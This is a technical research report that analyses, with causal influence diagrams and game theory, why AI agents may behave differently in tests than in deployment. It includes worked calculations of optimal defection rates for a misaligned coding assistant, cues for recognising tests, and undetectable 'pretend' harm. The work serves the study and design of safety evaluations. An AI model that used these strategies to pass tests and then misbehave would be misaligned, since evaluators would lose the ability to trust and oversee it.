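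The difference in the monitor's flag rate can be described as a change in either its function or its noise. Suppose the monitor rolls a ten-sided die whenever the agent takes the shortcut, and raises a flag on a roll of 9 or less in the test but only on a 1 in deployment. Then the function has changed, while the noise, which is the die roll, is the same. Alternatively, the monitor might flag every shortcut taken while it is running, but run 90% of the time in the test and 10% in deployment. In that case, only the noise has changed. Both descriptions give the same flag rates, and both count as a shift on $F$ under the definition.

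Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, show how to represent shifts in the graph. They study transportability, or when researchers can apply a causal effect measured in one population to another. Their selection diagram starts from the causal graph that the two populations share. For each variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations, they add a square "selection node" with an arrow into that variable. Researchers who leave out a node are making a substantive assumption that the mechanism is the same in both populations. If they add a node to every variable, they make no such assumption and so cannot carry any findings from one population to the other.

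The monitor example needs one selection node, pointing into $F$. $U$ has none because the payoffs are the same in both environments. From the node's position, the evaluator can see which number to find out before relying on the test result. The node marks only a possible difference, so it does not show whether the environments actually differ there or by how much.

Pearl and Bareinboim stress that statistics alone may not reveal which mechanism has changed. In one of their examples, researchers test a treatment in Los Angeles and want to apply the result in New York, where people's language skills differ. Language skill doesn't affect the outcome, but it is a proxy for age, which nobody measured. The data on language skills fit two explanations. If New Yorkers simply acquire the skills at a different age, the average effect of the treatment carries over unchanged. If the cities have different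 age distributions, it may not, because people of different ages may respond differently to the treatment.

An evaluator who only counted flags would make a similar mistake and conclude that the deployment monitor is stricter, although it is much more lenient. An optimal agent works honestly in the test, so the monitor raises no flags there. In deployment the agent always takes the shortcut, and the monitor flags 10% of tasks. To compare the monitors, the evaluator has to make the agent take the shortcut in both environments and compare $P(F = 1 \mid do(D = \text{shortcut}))$, which is 0.9 in the test and 0.1 in deployment.

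The more recent *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) uses selection diagrams and data from other environments to help an agent choose well in a new one. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) warns that if the distribution of a hidden common cause changes, every variable it affects needs to be marked in the diagram. For instance, less experienced users in deployment might both set vaguer tasks and overlook more of the agent's errors.

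Selection diagrams are most useful when evaluation and deployment have the same graph, because comparing the graphs then shows no difference. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) explains that the standard setting requires both environments to have the same variables and the same graph. Pearl and Bareinboim say this requirement can be relaxed, but they leave aside the harder cases, such as an arrow that changes direction or a study population with arrows that the target population lacks. An evaluator would therefore compare the arrows first, then use selection nodes for the part of the graph that the environments share.

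### Finding the route that carries the incentive

With a full model, the evaluator can also ask which path through the graph makes the difference. A path-specific effect compares the utility of a default action with the utility of another action whose influence travels only along chosen arrows, while everything else behaves as if the agent had taken the default action. Everitt and colleagues note that an instrumental control incentive corresponds to a natural indirect effect, which is a path-specific effect along the paths through one variable.

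In the monitor example, let honest work be the default. Switching to the shortcut gains 0.8 along the direct arrow from decision to payoff, in both environments. Along the route through the flag, it loses 1.8 in the test and 0.2 in deployment. The totals are

$$\text{test: } 0.8 - 1.8 = -1.0, \qquad \text{deployment: } 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6.$$

The temptation is the same in both environments, so all of the difference comes from the flag. The effects through the two routes add up exactly because the penalty from the flag is the same whatever the agent did; if the penalty varied, they might not. The same calculation could show how much of a coding agent's gain in test score comes through the quality of its code.

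*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses these effects to design training objectives. In one example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. It earns 1 by the long route and 10 by the short one, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person and takes the short route. The paper's method instead calculates the reward as if the person had stayed on the path, so pushing earns nothing and the agent takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short route, so it still responds to where the person is.

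In another test, on a simulated content recommender, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy. It did not stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw.

These effects can be difficult to measure. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot determine the effects they need, because the calculation combines what happens after one action with what would have happened after another, and no single episode contains both. Carey raises the same problem for the strength of control incentives in general. Further assumptions can make the calculation possible, and they are easier to justify in a simulation. An evaluator may therefore be able to calculate how much a route matters in a simulated test but not in deployment.

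### Agents that make several decisions

Real agents usually make many decisions, and an incentive at one may depend on what the agent does at another. In the ice-cream example, pushing the person earns no reward by itself. If the agent then takes the short way, it gets 10, but if it would take the long way regardless, it gets 1 whether or not it pushes. Farquhar and colleagues deal with this by filling in the policy the agent expects to follow later, which leaves a single decision to analyse.

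Carey extends the definitions by asking whether an incentive is present at one decision under all policies for the other decisions or only under some, and whether those policies have to be optimal. In Carey's example, an agent sets the two wheels of a combination lock that opens at 9–9. If it has set the first wheel to 9, it has a control incentive on the second. It has no such incentive if it has set the first wheel to 8, because the lock then won't open whatever it does with the second. The incentive is therefore present under every optimal policy for the first wheel, but not under every policy. A test that started with the first wheel already at 8 would give the agent no control incentive on the second, even though an agent that dialled the whole combination in deployment would have one.

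The single-decision test can also rule out incentives when there are several decisions. Carey proves that one can apply it to any one decision by treating all the others as chance variables. If the test rules out a control, response or impact incentive, the agent does not have that incentive at that decision, whatever its policy at the others. If the test finds a path, the incentive exists for some choice of numbers and some policy at the other decisions, but it might disappear once the agent makes those decisions well.

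Value of information is harder to assess. The complete criterion applies to soluble diagrams, in which an agent may forget information only once it is no longer useful. These diagrams can be solved backwards, starting with the last decision. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) illustrates the method with a consumer who lives for two periods. The best policy in the second period is to spend everything, so the only remaining decision is how much to spend in the first.

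The method fails if two decisions affect the same utility and each depends on information that the other lacks, as when two copies of an agent edit the same program without seeing each other's work. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) proves that an observation can be valuable in many diagrams of this kind that earlier criteria left undecided, but it does not give a complete criterion. One obstacle is that an agent may be able to pass the same information along through its other decisions, in which case losing the observation would not lower its expected utility.

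The other approach treats the choice of a whole policy as one decision, so the single-decision theorem on control incentives applies in full. But the agent makes that choice before it observes anything, so no arrow leads into the decision and the diagram cannot admit a response incentive on any variable. In this diagram, an agent that always obeys its stop button differs from one that ignores it only in the policy it chose. To compare how an agent responds to its surroundings in evaluation and deployment, the evaluator has to keep the individual decisions separate in the diagram.

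The evaluator should use the same approach for both environments. Carey shows why with a Q-learning agent in a task with two time steps. If the modeller treats the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, the diagram admits a control incentive on the next state. The effect on the next state is only a side effect if the modeller instead treats the agent as just the part that picks the action with the highest predicted reward. The physical system is identical in both cases, so an evaluator who used one description for the test and the other for deployment would find a difference that does not exist.

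### Which differences show up

Some differences do not show up even in a full model, because the modeller may have left out a relevant variable or the agent may be wrong about its situation. Control incentives depend on the actual environment, but intent, as Carey defines it, depends on the agent's beliefs. If the agent in the monitor example wrongly expected the deployment monitor to be as strict as the test monitor, it would keep working honestly.

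| Kind of difference | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Added or removed variable | Customers' files exist only in deployment | Visible in the graph |
| Added or removed arrow | The operator acts on the score only in the test | Visible in the graph |
| Changed probability | The monitor flags 90% of shortcuts in the test and 10% in deployment | Visible only with numbers |
| Changed payoff | A flag costs 2 in the test and 0.5 in deployment | Visible only with numbers |
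| Added or removed observation | The agent can read the monitor's log only in deployment | Visible in the graph |
| Changed reliability of an observation | The agent sees the same status report, but it is wrong more often in deployment | Visible only with numbers |
| Variable missing from both diagrams | The agent recognises the name of the test server, and the modeller has not included the name | Invisible |
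| Mistaken belief | The agent overestimates how strict the deployment monitor is | Invisible |

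## Second view: one diagram with a variable for the environment

Suppose an agent recognises the name of the test server and behaves better there than in deployment. Two separate diagrams cannot represent an incentive to do this, even if both include the server's name, because the regime is constant within each diagram and the agent has no change to respond to.

Separate diagrams also have separate optimal policies, so using them assumes that the agent always knows whether it is in the test or in deployment. In the monitor example, the best choice differs between the two, but an agent can act on this only if it can tell them apart. If it can't, and the two are equally likely, the shortcut is worth 0 on average, compared with 0.2 for honest work, so an optimal agent works honestly in both.

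### Making the regime a variable

The alternative is to merge the two diagrams and add a chance variable $R$ for the regime, with the values test and deployment. Statisticians use a similar method. In *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2012) note that each regime should in general have its own graph, because the variables may behave differently across regimes. They still draw one influence diagram for all regimes, with nodes that indicate the regime, because they want to learn about one regime from data collected in another. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) similarly pools datasets from several contexts and adds variables that describe the context.

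In the statistical work on regimes, the indicator usually has no probabilities. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013), for example, treats it as a parameter that specifies which distribution applies. But an agent that is unsure of the regime has to consider how likely each one is, so here $R$ needs a probability distribution. Its probabilities represent how often the agent meets each regime or, if the agent is mistaken, how often it expects to.

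An arrow runs from $R$ to every variable that the two environments produce differently. In the monitor example, that variable is the flag $F$, so $R \to F$ replaces the selection node. If an arrow exists in only one environment, the variable it points to also gets an arrow from $R$. Each cue $C$ adds the path $R \to C \to D$.

A response incentive on $R$ now corresponds to the evaluators' question of whether the agent, with the same policy, would have decided differently if the same episode had been real work instead of a test.

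### When a cue matters

Take a merged diagram in which the agent observes a task $T$ and a cue $C$ before making its decision $D$. The task and the decision both affect the utility $U$. The cue is relevant to the task only as evidence about the regime, so no arrow runs from $C$ to $U$.

The response-incentive test first asks whether $C$ is requisite, meaning that a path between $C$ and $U$ stays open when one knows $T$ and $D$. Knowing $D$ blocks the path $C \to D \to U$, and knowing $T$ blocks every path that reaches utility through the task. An open path therefore has to run backwards from $C$ to $R$ and then on to $U$ by some other route. This gives two conditions for the cue to matter:

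1. The cue carries information about the regime that the agent's other observations do not already provide.
2. The regime bears on utility by a route that the agent's decision and other observations leave open.

If either condition fails, the minimal reduction removes the arrow $C \to D$. The first condition fails, for example, for a log file that only repeats the server's name, which the agent can already see. The second fails if the regime doesn't affect how much each decision is worth on a given task. The second condition can hold without a direct arrow from $R$ to $U$, as in the monitor example, where the regime affects the payoff through the flag.

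| What the regime affects, apart from the cue | Response incentive on the regime | Arrow from cue to decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ruled out | Not requisite |
| Only the task, which the agent observes | Possible, through the task | Not requisite |
| How the monitor works, which the agent does not observe | Possible, through the cue | Requisite |
| The payoff directly | Possible, through the cue | Requisite |

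A response incentive on $R$ is not a warning sign by itself, as the row about the task shows. Suppose evaluators set more programming puzzles than customers do, and the regimes differ in no other way. Changing the regime can change the task, and any competent agent responds to the task, so the diagram admits a response incentive on $R$ through $R \to T \to D$. This incentive is harmless because the agent still has no reason to treat the same puzzle differently in the two regimes.

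The university example has the same structure, with race acting through the high school. Everitt and colleagues left to future work a version of the criterion that distinguishes between paths. For the regime, one can avoid this limitation by applying the criterion to the cue $C$ instead. The cue can affect the decision only through its direct arrow, so the diagram admits a response incentive on $C$ exactly when that arrow is requisite.

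Researchers can make a similar separation in an experiment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) took tasks from real use of the coding agent Claude Code by staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, summarised them and reran them in an evaluation environment. Comparing these runs with the originals and with ordinary test tasks helps show whether a model recognises a test by its task or by its surroundings.

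The separation no longer holds if the task itself reveals that the agent is being evaluated, as when evaluators set puzzles that no customer would send. The agent may then use the task both as work to do and as evidence about the regime, and the arrow $T \to D$ represents both uses. Applying the value-of-information test to the regime itself helps here. If $R$ fails the test, the agent could not improve its decision by learning about the regime, even from cues that the modeller missed, such as the server's name in the opening example.

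A cue can be requisite even when the agent has good goals. An agent that cares about customers' files has good reason to be more careful on a customer's machine than on a dummy server, so it would benefit from knowing which one it is using. Its behaviour in the test would still be a poor guide to its behaviour in deployment, because it would be less careful in the test.

An agent may also respond to a cue even if it has no incentive to. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) calls an agent evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on anything that carries information about the regime. The dependence is incidental if the agent has overfitted to regularities in its tests, and strategic if the agent uses the information to pursue different objectives in different contexts. According to the paper, the two look the same within the tests. The diagram can rule out a strategic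 reason for responding to the cue, but not an incidental one.

### How accurate the cue has to be

The following numbers, invented for illustration, show how the strength of a cue affects its use. Half of all episodes are tests. An agent can work honestly or take a shortcut, with these payoffs:

| | Test | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut | 0 | 1 |

Let $q$ be the probability the agent gives to being in a test after seeing the cue. The expected payoffs are

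$$\text{honest work: } q + 0.6(1-q) = 0.6 + 0.4q, \qquad \text{shortcut: } 1 - q.$$

Honest work is at least as good when $0.6 + 0.4q \geq 1 - q$, or $q \geq 2/7$ (about 29%). Without a cue, $q$ is one half, so the agent works honestly and earns 0.8 on average.

We can now give the agent a cue that indicates the regime correctly with probability $a$ in either regime. If the cue indicates a test, honest work remains best. If it indicates deployment, the probability of a test falls to $1-a$, and the shortcut becomes better only if $1 - a < 2/7$. The cue therefore changes the agent's behaviour only if its accuracy is above $5/7$, or about 71%. An optimal agent ignores a cue that is right 70% of the time, even though it carries information about the regime.

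At an accuracy of 90%, the agent earns 0.96 on average when the cue indicates a test and 0.9 when it indicates deployment. The overall average is 0.93, so the cue is worth $0.93 - 0.80 = 0.13$. The agent now takes the shortcut in 10% of tests and 90% of deployment cases.

The graph is the same however accurate the cue is. The cue's arrow is requisite whether the cue is right 51% or 99% of the time, so the diagram admits a response incentive on the cue in either case. But the incentive is present only when the cue's accuracy is above the threshold. An evaluator who cannot remove every cue might still be able to make the remaining ones too unreliable to affect an optimal agent's choice.

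Accuracy is not all that matters, because a rare but unmistakable sign of deployment can be a bigger problem than a frequent, vague one. Radner and Stiglitz observed in 1984 that the first small amount of information may be worth nothing to a decision-maker. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) shows that this depends on how one measures the amount and which kind of information one adds. Suppose, in the present example, that a cue never appears in tests and appears in only 10% of real work. When it appears, the agent can be certain that it is in deployment, so it switches to the shortcut and gains 0.4. This happens in 5% of all episodes, so the cue is worth 0.02. Measured by mutual information, it carries less than half as much information about the regime as the 70% cue, which is worth nothing.

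The odds matter as well. If only 1% of episodes are tests, an agent with no cue takes the shortcut, because $q$ is far below $2/7$. To make it work honestly in a test, a symmetric cue has to be more than 97.5% accurate. With a 90% cue it would take the shortcut even during tests, where evaluators could see it. (An evaluator who chooses those odds with the agent's reaction in mind is a second player, not part of the chance variable.)

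### Bounding the gap by the information in the cue

An evaluator may not know the payoffs, and would then like a limit on how much the agent's behaviour could differ whatever they are. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, derives such a limit from the information available to the agent. Let $Z$ be everything the agent observes and $A$ its action. The mutual information $I(Z;R)$ measures how much seeing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the regime on average, and it is zero if $Z$ reveals nothing. Let $\ell(A,R)$ be the loss from the agent's action, between 0 and some maximum $B$. The theorem states that

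$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid \text{test}] - \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid \text{deployment}]\,\right| \;\leq\; B\sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)},$$

with information measured in natural units (nats).

The proof combines three inequalities. First, the gap in expected loss is at most $B$ times the total variation distance between the distributions of the agent's actions in the two regimes (the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions). Second, this distance is at most $\sqrt{2\,I(A;R)}$. Third, $I(A;R) \leq I(Z;R)$, because the regime can influence the agent's action only through what the agent observes.

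Suppose that in the payoff example every shortcut causes a loss of 1 and honest work causes no loss. A 90% cue carries 0.368 nats of information, so the bound is 0.86, close to the actual gap of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. A 70% cue gives a bound of 0.41, but the actual gap is zero because the agent ignores the cue. The bound is for the worst case, as Santos-Grueiro says, and does not predict what an agent will do.

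However, the theorem as stated is too general, because the step that uses the first inequality requires the loss function to be the same in both regimes. That inequality compares the expected value of a single function under two distributions of actions, and the appendix applies it to the loss function for tests. But the setup allows a different loss function in each regime, and according to the appendix, the proof does not assume the two are equal.

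A counterexample shows that this matters. An agent always deletes the files it finds, whatever it observes. The files on the test server are dummies, so the loss there is 0, but in deployment they belong to customers and the loss is 1. If the agent has no cue, $I(Z;R) = 0$ and the theorem implies that there is no gap. The actual gap is 1, because the same behavior has different consequences in the two regimes.

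One can repair the bound by adding the largest difference in loss that any single action can have between the regimes:

$$B\sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)} \;+\; \max_a \left|\,\ell(a,\text{test}) - \ell(a,\text{deployment})\,\right|.$$

For the agent that deletes files, this correctly gives $0 + 1 = 1$. It may be more practical to score test behaviour by the damage it would have done in deployment, counting each deleted dummy file as a customer's file. The loss function is then the same in both regimes, and the extra term disappears.

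The second inequality depends on test and deployment being equally likely. Santos-Grueiro states this assumption in the appendix, but the theorem in the main text mentions only a fixed probability for each regime. Suppose that tests make up 1% of cases and a cue reveals the regime perfectly. The agent behaves well in every test and causes a loss of 1 in every real case, so the gap is 1. But because there was little uncertainty about the regime before the cue, the cue carries only 0.056 nats, and the formula would limit the gap to 0.33.

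The appendix notes that the constant changes when the odds are unequal, but does not derive the new one. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, had already proved a result of the required kind in research on fairness. They limit how differently any algorithm can treat two groups of people by the information its input contains about group membership, and their bound includes the relative size of the groups. Applying the same approach here, with $p$ as the share of tests and one loss function for both regimes, gives

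$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid \text{test}] - \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid \text{deployment}]\,\right| \;\leq\; B\sqrt{\frac{I(Z;R)}{2p(1-p)}}.$$

At $p = 1/2$ this is Santos-Grueiro's formula. At $p = 0.01$ the limit for the perfect cue is 1.68, which is true but useless, since the gap can never exceed 1. The evaluator can also avoid the problem by measuring the information on a sample with equal numbers of tests and real cases. How differently a fixed policy acts in the two regimes does not depend on how common each regime is, so the original formula is valid for such a sample. (The appendix also drops a factor of 2 in its last step, but this does no harm, because a tighter version of the first inequality makes the factor unnecessary.)

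In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a simpler bound that doesn't involve the odds. They study agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools, and assume that the same reward, between 0 and 1, applies in evaluation and deployment. An agent's expected reward then differs between the two by at most the total variation distance between their task distributions. If that distance is 0.1, the expected reward differs by at most 0.1.

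Cai and colleagues estimate this distance by sorting tasks into a finite number of categories and comparing how often each occurs in the two environments. They also require that an agent's expected reward vary little within each category. This requirement is hard to meet if cues let the agent recognise test versions of a task and it treats them differently, because its reward may then vary widely within a category that looks uniform to the evaluator. The categories would have to separate tasks by their cues as well as their content.

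These bounds apply to any agent, including one that responds to a cue by accident, but they are loose if the cue is strong. The graphical test can rule out an incentive even if the agent knows the regime for certain. For example, the coding agent whose only goal is quality has no reason to respond to the server's name, because the regime doesn't affect how its code determines quality. So if the cue is strong, the evaluator has to rely on the second condition failing, which means that the regime doesn't affect utility. Santos-Grueiro proposes training a model to disregard signs of the regime, which addresses the first condition.

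### Recovering the two diagrams

Merging the diagrams loses the information about which paths exist in which environment. For the coding agent that wants to stay in service, the separate diagrams differed in their control incentives on the score and quality. The merged diagram admits control incentives on both, so it no longer shows the difference that the comparison was meant to find.

The counterfactual oracle is a worse case, because merging creates a path that neither diagram contains. With the erasure as the regime variable, the merged diagram has both the arrow from answer to world and the arrow from world to reward, although no regime has both. The merged diagram therefore admits a control incentive on the world, which the oracle's design prevents.

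The evaluator can solve this by fixing $R$ at one value and deleting the arrows that have no effect under that value. Didelez and colleagues likewise give each node all the parents it has in any regime, then remove the arrows that a regime cuts off when they check an independence under that regime. Deleting the inactive arrows for each value of $R$ recovers the two original diagrams. The evaluator can then look for response incentives in the merged diagram and for control incentives in the two recovered ones.

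The modeller needs a record of which arrows hold in which regime, which the merged graph alone doesn't provide. *Causal discovery with endogenous context variables* (2024) describes a labelled graph that does. Arrows that hold in every regime have no label, and each of the others is labelled with the regimes in which it holds. Labels don't help if the arrows from the two environments form a cycle. For example, evaluators might choose tasks to suit the monitor in testing, while operators adjust the monitor to suit the task in deployment. A causal influence diagram can't contain a cycle, so the modeller has to give one of the variables a separate copy for each regime.

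It can be unclear which arrows to delete. Rabel, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems*, give the example of a quantity that depends on temperature only above freezing. If winter temperatures never rise above freezing, winter data show no dependence, although the mechanism is the same all year. They therefore define two graphs for each regime. In winter, the "descriptive" graph omits the arrow and the "physical" graph keeps it.

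An evaluator who draws the test diagram from logs faces the same choice. Suppose a monitor raises a flag only when an agent deletes more than 100 files, and no agent has deleted more than ten during testing. The logs show no effect of the agent's decision on the flag. If the test server holds only ten files, the agent cannot trigger the flag there, and the evaluator can delete the arrow from the decision to the flag. If the server holds thousands, an agent could still trigger it, so the arrow has to stay.

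## Third view: evaluation and deployment as one game

In the first two views, the evaluator is just part of the agent's environment, and nothing connects what the agent does in a test with what it can do after release. But companies usually release an agent only if it does well enough in tests, so an agent that cares about what happens after release has a reason to care about its test results.

For this reason, *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) treats evaluation and deployment as two stages of one game, with the evaluator as a second decision-maker. In the simplest version, the evaluator tests one copy of an AI system, sees whether it complies or defects, and decides whether to deploy the system. If so, a second copy acts in the real world. A misaligned system gets a payoff of 1 if it takes its preferred action there,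 and 0 if the evaluator never deploys it.

This analysis applies even if the system doesn't reason strategically, as long as it behaves as if it did. In one of their examples, researchers evolved digital organisms and tried to prevent fast replication by checking replication rates in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in every episode except the ones they checked.

### Drawing the evaluator as a player

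A multi-agent influence diagram is an influence diagram in which each decision and each utility belongs to a particular agent. The game above can be drawn with these variables:

- $V$, whether the agent is aligned with the evaluator or misaligned;
- $D_1$, what the agent does in the test;
- $S$, the test score;
- $L$, the evaluator's decision whether to release the agent;
- $D_2$, what the agent does in deployment;
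- $U_A$ and $U_E$, the utilities of the agent and the evaluator.

The agent knows its own type, so $V$ has arrows to $D_1$ and $D_2$. $V$ also has an arrow to $U_A$. The test gives the arrows $D_1 \to S \to L$. $L$ and $D_2$ each have arrows to both utilities. If the evaluator doesn't release the agent, both utilities are zero, and $D_2$ represents only what the agent would have done.

The test decision has no direct arrow to either utility, because nothing that happens in the test matters in itself. It affects the agent's utility only through the path $D_1 \to S \to L \to U_A$, so the diagram admits a control incentive on the score and on the release decision. Separate diagrams for evaluation and deployment could fail to show these incentives. If the agent cares only about what it does in deployment, its utility doesn't appear in the evaluation diagram, which then shows no incentives.

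*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) draws the overseer's decision in this way. In its game, an AI system of unknown type either helps humans or doesn't, and a human then decides whether to shut it down. The system gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if it is shut down, but only 1 is at stake in whether it acts as its type prefers. The game has a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing policy alone, in which both types help. The human therefore learns nothing about the system's type from its behaviour and never shuts it down.

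Ward and colleagues define an incentive to influence a variable at such an equilibrium. Roughly, the agent has this incentive if the variable would have turned out differently had the agent followed some worse policy and the other players adapted to it. They define incentives to signal and to deceive in terms of influence. To find any of these incentives, the evaluator has to know the equilibrium, which requires knowing the payoffs as well as the graph.

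### One decision rule for both stages

The diagram has no arrow from $D_1$ to $D_2$, because the deployed copy doesn't remember the test. In game theory, an agent has imperfect recall if it forgets something it once knew or did. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a forgetful agent, which forgets what it saw or chose, from an absent-minded one, which can't tell whether it has already made a decision.

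The ordinary diagram looks the same for a forgetful agent and an absent-minded one. Fox and colleagues show the difference by adding a node for each decision rule. A forgetful agent has one rule for $D_1$ and another for $D_2$, while an absent-minded agent has a single rule with arrows to both decisions. If that single rule involves chance, the agent randomises separately at each decision. Two decisions can share a rule only if they offer the same options and the same kinds of observation.

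Their example is a driver who passes two identical exits and can't remember whether the first has gone by. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If the driver continues with probability $c$ at each exit, the expected payoff is $4c(1-c) + c^2$, which peaks at 4/3 when $c = 2/3$. Always leaving gives 0 and always continuing gives 1, so the driver does best by randomising. A misaligned agent under evaluation is in a similar position. It would like to comply in the test and defect in deployment, but has to use one rule for both.

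Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, point out that evaluators can impose this on an AI system much more easily than on a person. They can run many copies with identical memories, and make the test tasks look like the real one. (An absent-minded agent might also change its mind partway through, depending on how it estimates where it is. Chen and colleagues assume that it keeps to the plan it would have chosen in advance.)

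### A thousand tests and ten thousand uses

Kovařík and colleagues consider a company that has built a coding assistant and worries that it might deliberately write code with security vulnerabilities. The company runs 1,000 tests and expects 10,000 uses after release. It initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, and will release it only if it sees no defection in the tests.

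A naive safety case assumes that a misaligned assistant defects at a fixed rate, say 1% of the time, whatever the situation. Such an assistant would pass 1,000 tests with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%, while an aligned assistant always passes. If the odds that the assistant is misaligned start out even, 1,000 clean tests reduce them to less than 1 in 20,000. This calculation assumes that the assistant ignores the tests when it decides how often to defect.

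At the other extreme, a strategic assistant always knows whether it is being tested. It complies in every test and defects in every real use, so a clean record leaves the odds even. Testing can still show that the assistant can write secure code, since it can't fake an ability it lacks. Adding tests doesn't help if the assistant recognises them too. As Santos-Grueiro argues, broader testing may move the failures to situations the agent can distinguish from tests.

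The third case is a strategic assistant that can't tell tests from real uses. It has to choose one probability of complying, $c$, for all of them. Let $N$ be the number of tests, and let a real use be worth 1 to the assistant if it defects and $u$ if it complies. It passes the tests with probability $c^N$, so its expected payoff per planned use is

$$c^N\,[(1-c) + cu] = c^N - (1-u)\,c^{N+1}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

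$$N c^{N-1} = (N+1)(1-u)\,c^N, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{N}{(N+1)(1-u)}.$$

Suppose first that $u = 0$, so that complying in deployment is worth no more to the assistant than not being deployed. With 1,000 tests, its best defection rate is $1 - 1000/1001 = 1/1001$. At that rate, it passes all the tests with probability $(1000/1001)^{1000}$, or about 37%, and if it passes, it defects in about 10 of the 10,000 uses.

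The tests therefore help by catching a misaligned assistant 63% of the time and by making one that gets through comply almost always. But a clean record is much weaker evidence of alignment than in the naive case, because it lowers the probability of misalignment only from 50% to about 27%.

### What complying is worth to the agent

The formula gives $c = 1$ when $u = 1/(N+1)$, so with 1,000 tests the best defection rate is zero once complying is worth at least 1/1,001 as much as defecting. If an assistant that always complies began defecting with a tiny probability, then for each unit of that probability it would gain $1-u$ per use but lose $Nu$, because any of the $N$ tests might catch it. Defecting is worthwhile only if $1 - u > Nu$, which means $u < 1/(N+1)$.

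Small changes in $u$ near zero therefore have large effects. The figures below, calculated for this report from the formula, assume 1,000 tests and 10,000 uses. A negative $u$ means the assistant would rather not be deployed than comply.

| Value of complying ($u$) | Best defection rate | Chance of passing the tests | Defects in use if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1.09% | 0.002% | 109 |
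| −0.001 | 0.20% | 14% | 20 |
| 0 | 0.10% | 37% | 10 |
| 0.0005 | 0.05% | 61% | 5 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

In the last row, the tests detect nothing and the company still puts the chance of misalignment at 50%, but the assistant behaves perfectly. In the first row, the assistant dislikes complying so much that it takes bigger risks, and the company almost certainly catches it.

A misaligned assistant causes $10{,}000\,c^{1000}(1-c)$ defects on average, counting the cases in which it fails the tests and causes none. As long as it complies at the same rate in tests and in use, this average can't exceed about 3.7, whatever its goal or the value of $u$. The assistant reaches this limit when $u = 0$, because the average is then exactly what it maximises. Doubling the number of tests would roughly halve the limit.

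### When more tests are worthless

This changes if the agent can sometimes tell that it is in deployment. Kovařík and colleagues use a model from the earlier paper by Chen and colleagues, in which the agent usually sees nothing informative but occasionally finds conclusive evidence that it is in a test or in deployment. A misaligned agent then complies when it is certain it is in a test and defects when it is certain it is in deployment. Its best choice is harder to determine when it has no such evidence.

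Suppose that conclusive signs appear only in deployment, in a share $r$ of uses, and that $u = 0$. If the agent complies with probability $c$ when it sees no sign, its expected payoff per use is $c^N[1-(1-r)c]$. This is the earlier expression with $r$ in place of $u$, so the same threshold applies. With 1,000 tests, if at least one use in 1,001 has a conclusive sign, the agent always complies when it sees none. If one use in 1,000 has a sign, the agent passes every test and then defects in about 10 of the 10,000 uses. Without the signs, it would also defect about 10 times if released, but the company would have a 63% chance of stopping it before release.

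More tests can reduce the chance of catching the agent. If one use in 2,000 carries a sign that it is not a test, 1,000 tests catch the agent 39% of the time, but 2,000 tests never do, because the agent then does better by waiting for such a sign. The average number of defects falls from about six to five, and adding more tests can't reduce it further.

Signs that appear only in tests do less damage. If the agent recognises half of 1,000 tests, only the other 500 constrain it. It still passes 37% of the time but defects in about 20 uses instead of 10. If it recognises nearly all the tests, its best policy is to defect whenever it sees no sign of a test.

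An agent can also wait for a better opportunity to misbehave without recognising deployment. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the game to several kinds of task and several rounds of deployment. For example, a language model might always behave well when writing essays because it hopes to be deployed and misbehave when writing code. Good behaviour on one kind of task may then depend on what the agent expects to gain from another.

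Chen and colleagues show that test tasks don't have to copy real ones perfectly. If every sign the agent might see in deployment also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability, enough tests will almost certainly expose a misaligned agent that would rather not be deployed than comply. So an evaluator might do better to add apparent signs of deployment to the tests than to remove the remaining signs of testing. It is unclear whether this is feasible for capable systems. Kovařík and colleagues note that advanced AI could help evaluators write realistic tests but would also be better at spotting fakes.

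### Harm the evaluator does not recognise

The example assumes that the company recognises every defection it tests for. Kovařík and colleagues relax this assumption by adding a third action, "pretend", which serves the agent's goals as well as possible without any risk of detection. An assistant might leave a weakness that looks like an honest mistake. Pretending is worth less to a misaligned agent than defecting but more than complying. Since the evaluator can't distinguish pretending from complying, a misaligned agent never complies.

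The earlier formula still gives the rate of open defection if $u$ is the value of pretending. With 1,000 tests, an agent that gets even 0.1% as much from pretending as from defecting never defects openly. It passes every test and may do some hidden harm in all 10,000 uses. The limit of 3.7 defections on average still holds, but only for harm that the company would have recognised.

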